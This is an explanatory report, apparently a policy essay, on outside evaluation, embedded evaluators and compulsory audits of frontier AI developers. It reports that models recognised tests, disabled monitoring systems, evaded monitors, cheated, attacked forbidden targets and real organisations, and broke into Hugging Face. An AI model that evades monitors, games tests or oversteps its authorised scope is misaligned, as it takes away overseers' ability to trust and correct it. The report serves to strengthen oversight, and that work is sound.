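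One remedy is to make the tests more like real work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to a coding assistant, replayed them up to the last step, and let Astra continue in a simulated workspace. Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these, far less than in Apollo's scenarios. It took seriously objectionable actions, such as disabling a monitoring system, in 34 cases, compared with 73 for Sol. The improvement was about as large in the cases where neither model mentioned a test. This is probably the best evidence that Astra really behaves better than Sol. An outside tester with only API access couldn't have run this test, because it requires the company's private records.

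O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* recommends that policymakers keep models' reasoning readable, standardise outside access and strengthen safeguards after release. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators now need white-box access, because a deceptive model that recognises a test could appear harmless in its outputs.

In June METR had taken some comfort from how openly Sol cheated and how many incidents OpenAI had shared, which made it expect OpenAI to notice worse tendencies as well. METR added that it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Ten weeks later OpenAI released Astra, which misbehaved less than Sol in most of OpenAI's tests and was better at evading monitors when OpenAI instructed it to. METR thinks ordinary tests before release, which don't give outsiders deep access to the developer's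 internal systems, can't settle what these results mean.

### Examining the training run

Apollo Research wants outsiders to assess the training run as well as the final checkpoint. By the end of training, a model may have learned to recognise tests and to keep incriminating remarks out of its reasoning. Earlier checkpoints come from before it learned this, and the training records show which behaviour was rewarded. Suppose attacks in a test became rarer just as remarks about being tested became more common. This pattern, which the final checkpoint alone can't show, would make a careful inspector suspect that the model had learned to pass the test.

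Results from Astra's training support the idea. Astra's ability to control its written reasoning rose especially during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. OpenAI had not seen this in earlier models. OpenAI also tracked how often Astra's good behaviour in tests seemed to depend on its reasoning about oversight. It did this over the course of training because that reasoning might later disappear from the text.

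Apollo concedes that developers understand their own training runs far better than an outsider can, but argues that explaining how scheming arises takes skills that developers don't need for building products. An outside group could develop these skills and spread the cost over several companies if such assessments became normal practice. The group could also read confidential records and publish only its conclusion, which would make the developer's claims more credible without revealing the developer's secrets.

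Whether this would slow releases depends on when the assessor starts. Ten checkpoints examined in Apollo's three days would get about seven hours each, which is far too little. But an assessor who followed the training as it happened would finish most of the work before the developer settled on the final version. That requires standing access to the company, similar to what some evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are due to have. AISI made a related proposal in its October 2024 account of its early lessons, favouring tests when a model in training surpasses the previous best, when the developer adds a significant tool or feature, and when outside research makes the model more capable.

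### What behavioural tests can support

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) makes the most general criticism of current practice. It compares 21 laws, treaties and guidelines with the access that outside testers routinely get. Many of these texts call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, that it won't escape human control, or that its most dangerous abilities stay within limits. But testers can usually observe only behaviour, and a model that conceals an aim throughout a test produces the same outputs as one without it. The paper calls a safety claim fragile, though possibly still true, if nobody independent can reproduce the check or if the evidence is of the wrong kind for the claim.

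They accept behavioural tests for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or the presence of an ability. Results from 2025 and 2026 support this, since a few successes were enough to show that a model had an ability. Behavioural tests revealed the holes in ChatGPT Agent, the cheating by Sol and the supply-chain attacks by Astra. OpenAI reports that it also classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for hacking because of such tests, in which the model broke out of a browser's protections and took control of an operating system.

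The same documents also show how little a reassuring test result proves. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems with an easier, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target 55.4% of the time at its highest setting, and Astra never did. In a different scenario run by AISI, however, Astra attacked forbidden targets in 60 of 499 runs. Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target, but when OpenAI's own experts gave the model up to 64 helper agents and many hours, it developed working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. These results don't contradict each other, because the targets and conditions differed, but a regulator who saw only the reassuring result in each pair would have been badly misled.

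Seth and Sankarapu are right about claims of absence, but their remedy is less certain to work. They propose limiting the weight that laws give to behavioural evidence and letting outsiders test the model's internals. These tests would include probes (small detectors trained on a network's internal activity) and comparisons of the model before and after training, which fits well with Apollo's proposal. They cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, the probes would catch 95 to 99 of the 100 deceptive answers in a set of 100,000, but would also raise about 1,000 false alarms. An inspector would have to examine about eleven flagged answers to find each deceptive one. This is still useful, since nobody could read all 100,000, but the lack of an alarm doesn't prove the absence of deception either.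 Seth and Sankarapu say that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

### Holding back releases and tests

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to the kind of attack that AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra, but this is the outlet's interpretation. OpenAI acted on its own tests, and it had released GPT-6 Astra knowing of AISI's result. Under voluntary agreements, outside testers can give a company a reason to delay a release but can't require it to.

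OpenAI's customers went without a stronger model, and OpenAI gave competitors time to catch up. But it kept developing the Astra line, and nine weeks later AISI published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra. A delay of roughly that length is short compared with the 18 months RDW spent on Tesla's driving system, but it is about as long as the 60 days between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, so a developer that accepts it may fall a version behind.

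At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during evaluations that were meant to be isolated, because an outside testing environment was still connected to the internet. AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its own hacking tests also took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations that summer.

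According to OpenAI, AISI gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions closer to those of a human attacker. Cutting off that access protects bystanders, but it makes the test less realistic and probably easier for the model to recognise, which weakens the evidence. AISI has since tightened the security of its test environments and said on 1 October that work remained. Rebuilding the environments takes up the time of the specialists who run the tests, and while external evaluations are halted, a developer has less independent evidence about its models' hacking skills.

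## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra and considered some of its own results weak evidence. An audit that takes months may produce a report that looks much the same, so readers need a way to tell how much confidence each report deserves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. It defines an audit as a review in which outside experts with access to confidential information check a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against standards.

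### Four levels of assurance

The levels differ in how much the auditors can see for themselves rather than take on trust. The durations and costs in the table are rough.

| Level | Access | What the audit can show | What it can miss | Readiness | Duration and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some confidential information, much of it chosen by the company | Properties of a particular system | Risks elsewhere in the company, and whatever the company leaves out | The best of current practice | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 |
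| 2 | More confidential information, with less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company, including from models it uses only internally | Careful deception by the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers | Months, $1 million or more |
| 3 | The full range of systems and processes, with few assumptions | Most of what the company itself could find out | Some deception by the company | Not yet feasible | Continuing, several million dollars a year |
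| 4 | Enough to verify the company's own evidence | That the company has not deceived the auditors about anything important | Faults the company doesn't know about either | Not yet feasible | Continuing, several million dollars a year |

Even level 4 rules out only deception by the company. A model that hides an aim from its developer could also hide it from the auditors, unless their methods are better than the developer's.

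If an auditor costs $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing, the price of a level 1 audit would cover one or two years of one person's work. That is 44 to 88 working weeks, more than the 40 person-weeks assumed earlier for inspecting a frontier model. Auditing all 36 versions a year in that example at level 1 would cost between $11 million and $22 million. That is little money for companies of this size, so cost alone is a poor reason not to do it.

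Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They also want audits to cover the whole company, because testing one component in isolation can lead to a wrong conclusion about the whole. Such a test would miss a cause like the remote assistant in Michigan who misinformed a Waymo taxi. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that do such assessments, including METR and Apollo, so they have a professional interest in more auditing.

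### Checking each part as often as it changes

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion may become misleading "within days or weeks". They propose stating the assumptions each finding depends on and having the finding lapse automatically when any of them no longer holds.

They also propose matching the frequency of checks to the pace of change. Governance and safety culture change slowly, so auditors can examine them in depth at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would run continuously on whatever can change daily, such as the model's settings or its behaviour when customers' programs call it.

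The reason for separating these checks is easy to show with invented figures. Suppose that a conclusion depends on the rules for approving a release, which change once a year on average, on the model, which changes every 60 days, and on filters and settings, which change every 14 days. If the changes come at random and independently, their rates add up:

1/R = 1/365 + 1/60 + 1/14, so R ≈ 11 days.

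A three-week audit with a single overall conclusion would then have only a 15% chance of being current on the day it is delivered. Separate findings are much more likely to be current. The chance is 94% for a three-week audit of the approval rules, 70% for a three-week audit of the model, and 93% for a daily automatic check of the settings.

When the parts have separate findings, someone has to decide whether they are still safe together, which was the difficulty with the two hospital programs in Schnurr's example. An automatic check can detect that a setting has changed without showing whether the change matters. A review triggered by an incident can happen only if the auditors hear of the incident.

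### Reviews by visitors

METR had reviewed safety work at Anthropic and OpenAI for about a year before either company let evaluators work inside it. The table is based on METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, and on press reports of its investigations.

| Published | What METR examined | Time and staff |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 days from the version reviewed to the review |
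| March 2026 | Part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents | One person, three weeks |
| May 2026 | The section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report | At least 69 days from report to review |
| August 2026 | The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, with Redwood Research | Six days at OpenAI, over three visits |
| October 2026 | OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, with Redwood Research | Two people, three weeks |
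| November 2026 | The section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report | At least 66 days from report to review |

In its first such review, in October 2025, METR (2025) relied partly on confidential documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. For the Opus 4.6 review, METR (2026) received the complete sabotage report, including the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR judged that publishing them would have harmed Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk.

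The May review was more critical. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR considered part of the evidence, an internal survey about how staff used the model, weak because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and published an updated review to cover the changes. A careful outsider with documents can therefore find real errors in a company's case, but a two-month wait is long when new models come out about every two months.

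METR has also tried a format that doesn't depend on release dates. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several companies provided their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved what confidential information METR could disclose. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, much like the regular assessments Brundage and colleagues want.

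The Hugging Face investigation shows how much outside evaluators depend on the company they are examining for data. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. According to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. They noticed gaps in the data, and OpenAI supplied a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, so under the original plan they would have written their report from less complete records.

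OpenAI redacted confidential information from that report. The investigators also changed its structure, emphasis and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They admitted worrying that a harsh report might deter developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and said this had influenced what they wrote and redacted. They stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But an inspector with a legal right to enter would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

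The three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring system had stricter terms. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the two researchers on site and that their OpenAI laptops or other devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report on several vulnerabilities. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, 72 days after the test ended, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI says it has fixed the faults that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers have not verified this. The test covered the monitoring system as of 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system during the test.

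### Amodei's argument for evaluators and a slower pace

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, he argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His plan has three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation among governments. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that his company would do the same.

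Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators, unlike visitors, could observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release and talk directly to employees. They could then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and look for things its staff have overlooked. Starting with evaluators also makes sense if companies are later to agree to slow down, because each will want evidence that its competitors are complying.

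The plan's slower pace lengthens the revision interval R, and its embedded evaluators shorten the part of the inspection time T that falls after release. If a version is replaced after 60 days, the finding from a 90-day inspection begun at release covers none of that version's life. Doubling the interval to 120 days raises the share covered to 25%. If evaluators inside the company could do 80 of the 90 days' work during training, the finding would cover 83% of the version's life even with a new version every 60 days.

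That figure depends on the assumption that what the evaluators learn from earlier checkpoints still holds for the finished model. Some of it won't, because a model can change a lot late in training. A slower pace also gives people time for work that evaluators can't start earlier, such as building harder tests, repairing the faults they find and training more evaluators.

Some in the industry see no need for a slower pace. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, as saying that a company that isn't confident in a product's safety shouldn't release it. This is sensible advice about products, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during an internal evaluation, before any decision about release. Huang's rule also lets the company that wants to sell a product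 judge whether it is safe. The Straits Times reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight.

The companies have accepted outside evaluators more readily than a slower pace. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says that AI companies present outside evaluators as a way to make the technology safer without slowing its development. Embedding evaluators can probably make it somewhat safer, but it doesn't provide the extra time that Amodei asked for.

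### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving a six-person team from METR employee-like access. The team has office space, company computers and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic employees may share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on the risk of misaligned models.

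The evaluators' access excludes customers' data, legally privileged communications, and details of the models' architecture (how the network is put together). According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a good enough reason. METR keeps the team separate from the rest of its staff, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

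METR may publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that both have agreed in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

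METR's team is the only one in Anthropic's highest tier. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in the August risk report. Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

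SecureBio's work belongs at level 1 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, since it covers one chapter of a report that Anthropic wrote. METR's access comes close to level 2, because the team can look for evidence itself, question staff and assess how the whole company works. It falls short of level 3 because six people can't examine the full range of the company's systems, they don't automatically see the architecture, and they still have to trust that the internal records are complete.

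### What METR could publish

Three weeks after the announcement, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. On the same day it published a review of what Anthropic's August report had said about automated research. The high-access assessment described a situation at most five weeks old, while the review covered a report more than two months old. This is some evidence that working inside a company makes findings more timely, although the two documents answer different questions.

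METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR used its right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about which were correct.

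Anthropic's reason is serious, because a description of how to speed up AI research could lead to the acceleration that worries Amodei. But an outside expert who disagrees with METR's interpretation can't examine the evidence and argue for another. METR may have close to level 2 confidence in its conclusions, while readers who can't see the evidence have to trust METR. The permission to describe redactions helps, because readers at least know where they have to rely on that trust.

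In negotiations with evaluators, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what the evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people cited in a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

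### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced on 16 November that it had signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase of embedded assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, the assessors may see model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, and talk to the responsible researchers. OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord.

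Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives details from the announcements. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims about subversion, by which they mean models covertly working against their developer's intentions:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
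- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

This work is a trial of Apollo's earlier proposal to examine the training run as well as the final checkpoint, with access to selected checkpoints and to records of how OpenAI intervened in training. Six people working for four months is two person-years. At the assumed $300,000 per person per year, that would cost about $600,000, the upper end of level 1. OpenAI may have replaced its current models by the time the four months end in mid-March 2027, but findings about how it trains models could still apply if its methods stay the same.

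METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far for misbehaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed. METR chooses its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in outline on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment after training. Goodfire will analyse the models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers find and correct faults during training, though it will also publish what it learns.

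Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Under a separate rule, Apollo can use information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning from the monitoring system. If the logs show the warning and the lack of a response, Apollo can publish the finding. Without such evidence, Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report only the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it makes employees' accounts least useful when the company disputes them.

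### Disputed access, and three dismissals

Critics say that these terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee worried about management would be unlikely to want OpenAI involved. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews.

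OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that they have a way to get statements from OpenAI about what they have learned informally.

OpenAI had meanwhile dismissed three employees who worked on safety. They later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to withdraw quietly. Boise State Public Radio gives no reason for the dismissals, so they may be unrelated to the employees' views on evaluators. Whatever the reason, dismissals like these could make other employees less willing to speak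 frankly.

Apollo's and METR's assessments at OpenAI belong between levels 1 and 2. The assessors' access to checkpoints and training records goes well beyond that of ordinary pre-release testing, and METR can decide what to look for within its subject. But each assessment covers only a few questions that the assessor and OpenAI agreed on, and the restrictions on conversations make the assessors more dependent on the company's official statements. Transluce's review of OpenAI's own tests is closer to level 1. Goodfire's work is hard to place on the scale because it mainly aims to help OpenAI's researchers.

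### Who pays the evaluators

The first embedded evaluator that Anthropic announced was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that the same announcement describes pooled or government funding as better. Anthropic can end the contract or choose another evaluator, whereas device makers, who also pay fees for the FDA's reviews, can't switch to a more lenient regulator.

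On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers published a letter calling for evaluators that no frontier AI company owns or governs, that do no other significant business with such companies, and that accept no payment that depends on their findings. The number of signatories later passed 200. The condition about other business is hard for Accenture to meet. It earns money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it benefits if its clients trust the leading models, and it plans to evaluate other developers. Anthropic sees Accenture's work with clients as an advantage, because Accenture knows how companies use AI in practice.

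METR planned to pay for its work at Anthropic itself. It says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives, and in August it reported about $71 million in commitments from the previous six months. Critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is also unusual. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

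A company can influence even an evaluator that funds its own work, because it can withdraw the evaluator's access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up for their privileged access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit work and industry jobs. They also suggest standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Of these measures, standard terms would probably do the most to protect access, since an evaluator who had published unfavourable findings could expect the same conditions the next time.

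### Six people in a large company

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but Krell points out that a large bank gets teams of them, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents while also designing its own tests, and to leave some things unexamined.

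Krell is right that six people can't cover everything, but the smaller exercises suggest they can still be useful. In three weeks, one METR employee found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring of its agents. A small team can find faults where it looks, but it can't show that the rest of the company is in order, which a higher assurance level would require.

Six people at each of six developers would make 36, about as many as the 33 inspectors estimated earlier. But the developers are drawing on the same few organisations. METR is working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and lists eight reviews or tests of their systems between March and November 2026. Because of the separation inside METR, its experts can't all help with the same assessment. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, to keep secrets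 from leaking. Such a rule would require more people with scarce skills and prevent an evaluator from comparing what two developers are doing.

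## Public inspectorates and compulsory audits of frontier developers

METR and Apollo work inside Anthropic and OpenAI at the companies' invitation. Since August 2026 the European Union has had the power to evaluate a general-purpose model without its developer's consent, and from 2028 Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Enforcing the EU law and complying with the Illinois one both require people with the same scarce skills as METR's and Apollo's staff.

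### What the EU's AI Office can demand

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Act's rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, but enforcement began only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament.

The Office can ask a developer for documents. If these don't show whether the developer complies, Article 92 of the Act lets the Office evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger from the most capable models that could do serious damage across the EU. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, so its inspectors could in principle see more than METR saw of GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever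 is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

Developers do not need the Office's approval before a release, so the Office is in much the same position as NHTSA, the American road safety agency. If the Office asked for documents on release day, received them after 30 days and then tested the model for three weeks, its finding would arrive on day 51. If the developer replaced the model after 60 days, the finding would cover only the last nine days, or 15% of the model's life. The Office could save time by collecting documents before release. It could also appoint outside experts under Article 92 to carry out the evaluation, but they would probably come from the few organisations that already work with the developers.

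Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Its safety chapter calls for qualified outside evaluators to test models that pose a systemic risk, in addition to the developers' own tests. It makes exceptions for a model at least as safe as another that has already gone through the process, and for a developer that searched early and still found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. This second exception is realistic, but it removes the outside test whenever evaluators are scarce.

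The Office also has no official standard to judge by. The European Parliament reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write standards for general-purpose models. Following the code does not give a developer the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would. The makers of high-risk products have waited more than three years for most of their standards, so the Office will probably have to evaluate several generations of models without any.

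### What an auditor will check in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), the law makes Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, and will probably cover "only a handful" of companies for now.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets two thresholds for compulsory audits. The developer must have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, counting later fine-tuning, and it and its affiliates must have had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. A company with less revenue that has trained such a model must still publish some information and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need an auditor.

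From 1 January 2028 each large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and involves weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised crimes by the model, or loss of control. The framework also covers the company's countermeasures, the security of the model's weights, the company's use of outside evaluators, and the risks from models that only its own staff use. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new or substantially modified model.

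The auditor checks whether the company has complied with these duties. The report must describe any important deviations, assess the company's internal controls, explain the audit's methods and name the people who took part.

Suppose a company's framework says it will test each new model's knowledge of biological weapons and add a filter if the model scores above 60%. The auditor can check when the company ran the test, what the model scored and whether the filter was on at release. But the law doesn't require the auditor to repeat the test or to consider whether 60% is too high. A company whose framework set the threshold at 90% could pass the audit with a more dangerous model. Each company also decides for itself when a model has changed enough to count as substantially modified, much as a hiring vendor does under the EU's internal control procedure.

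The audit is therefore closer to a SOC-2 certificate than to METR's tests, and its findings should stay current for longer than test results do. If a company's procedures change at random times, once a year on average, the findings of a 13-week audit have a 78% chance of still being current when the auditor delivers them. The law sets no deadline for finishing the audit, but the company must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it.

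### Access, secrecy and fines

An Illinois auditor has a right to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company may require the auditor to read this material on the premises and may restrict notes and copies. OpenAI set similar terms for the researchers who tested its monitoring system.

The public gets a summary and a redacted report. The company may remove trade secrets and anything that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom of information requests, so legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one. But the law doesn't clearly entitle them to it. If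 they can't get one, the state will have to trust the auditor about the evidence that matters most, as METR's readers had to trust METR after Anthropic's redactions.

Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents can report dangers or violations to the agency or the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that this protection goes further than California's and that New York's law has none. But the Illinois General Assembly left the auditor off the list of those who may receive such reports, so an engineer who knows that a test result in the files is misleading might be safer telling the attorney general than the auditor.

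The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the first fine is at most 0.2% of that revenue. Brundage and colleagues think a level 2 audit costs about $1 million too, so a company with a dangerous secret might find it cheaper to skip its first audit. The publicity would probably deter it more than the fine. A company can still release its next model after a bad audit.

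### Who can do the audits

The law requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, but sets no minimum number of such people. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the audit's result. The law doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a consulting company could audit a developer that also pays it for other work.

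CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill and that it passed the House 110–0. Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, said legislators had checked whether anyone could perform the audits and were satisfied that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could. TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification.

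Auditors would not have to judge whether a model was safe enough, which weakens TechNet's objection. They can check whether a company ran the tests it had promised mostly from records, and accounting firms have long experience of checking records. But assessing internal controls takes more judgement. An accountant can confirm that a safety team signed off a release and may not notice that the team had run the wrong test. Small specialist firms would be more likely to notice, but they have few staff. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start leaves the field roughly a year and a half to build the expertise.

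California, by contrast, regulates auditors without requiring any audits. Its Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which must show that they have the expertise to assess an AI system's risks and are independent of the companies they assess. No developer has to hire one, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* also describes the framework as voluntary. Developers still have some reason to pay for an audit, because one that follows the agency's standards counts as relevant evidence if someone sues them over harm, though it doesn't decide the case.

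A second law, AB 1405, requires the same agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, unregistered people may not sell or conduct the audits it covers, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors can't seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it, and members of the public can report misconduct. The agency had estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). At the $300,000 a year per auditor assumed earlier, that would pay for 17 to 33 auditors.

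Illinois developers need their first auditors in 2028, a year before California's register of auditors has to open. Illinois companies and officials will therefore have little help from lists compiled elsewhere when they decide which auditors are competent.

### Voluntary audits in Washington

The federal government has avoided compulsory measures. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that created a voluntary framework for developers to share models with federal evaluators. The order explicitly rules out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

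On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

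A company could use one auditor for both the accord and the Illinois law, but following the accord probably can't replace an Illinois audit. Illinois lets a developer follow federal rules instead of the state's only if those rules appear in a law, regulation or guidance document and require substantially equivalent independent audits.

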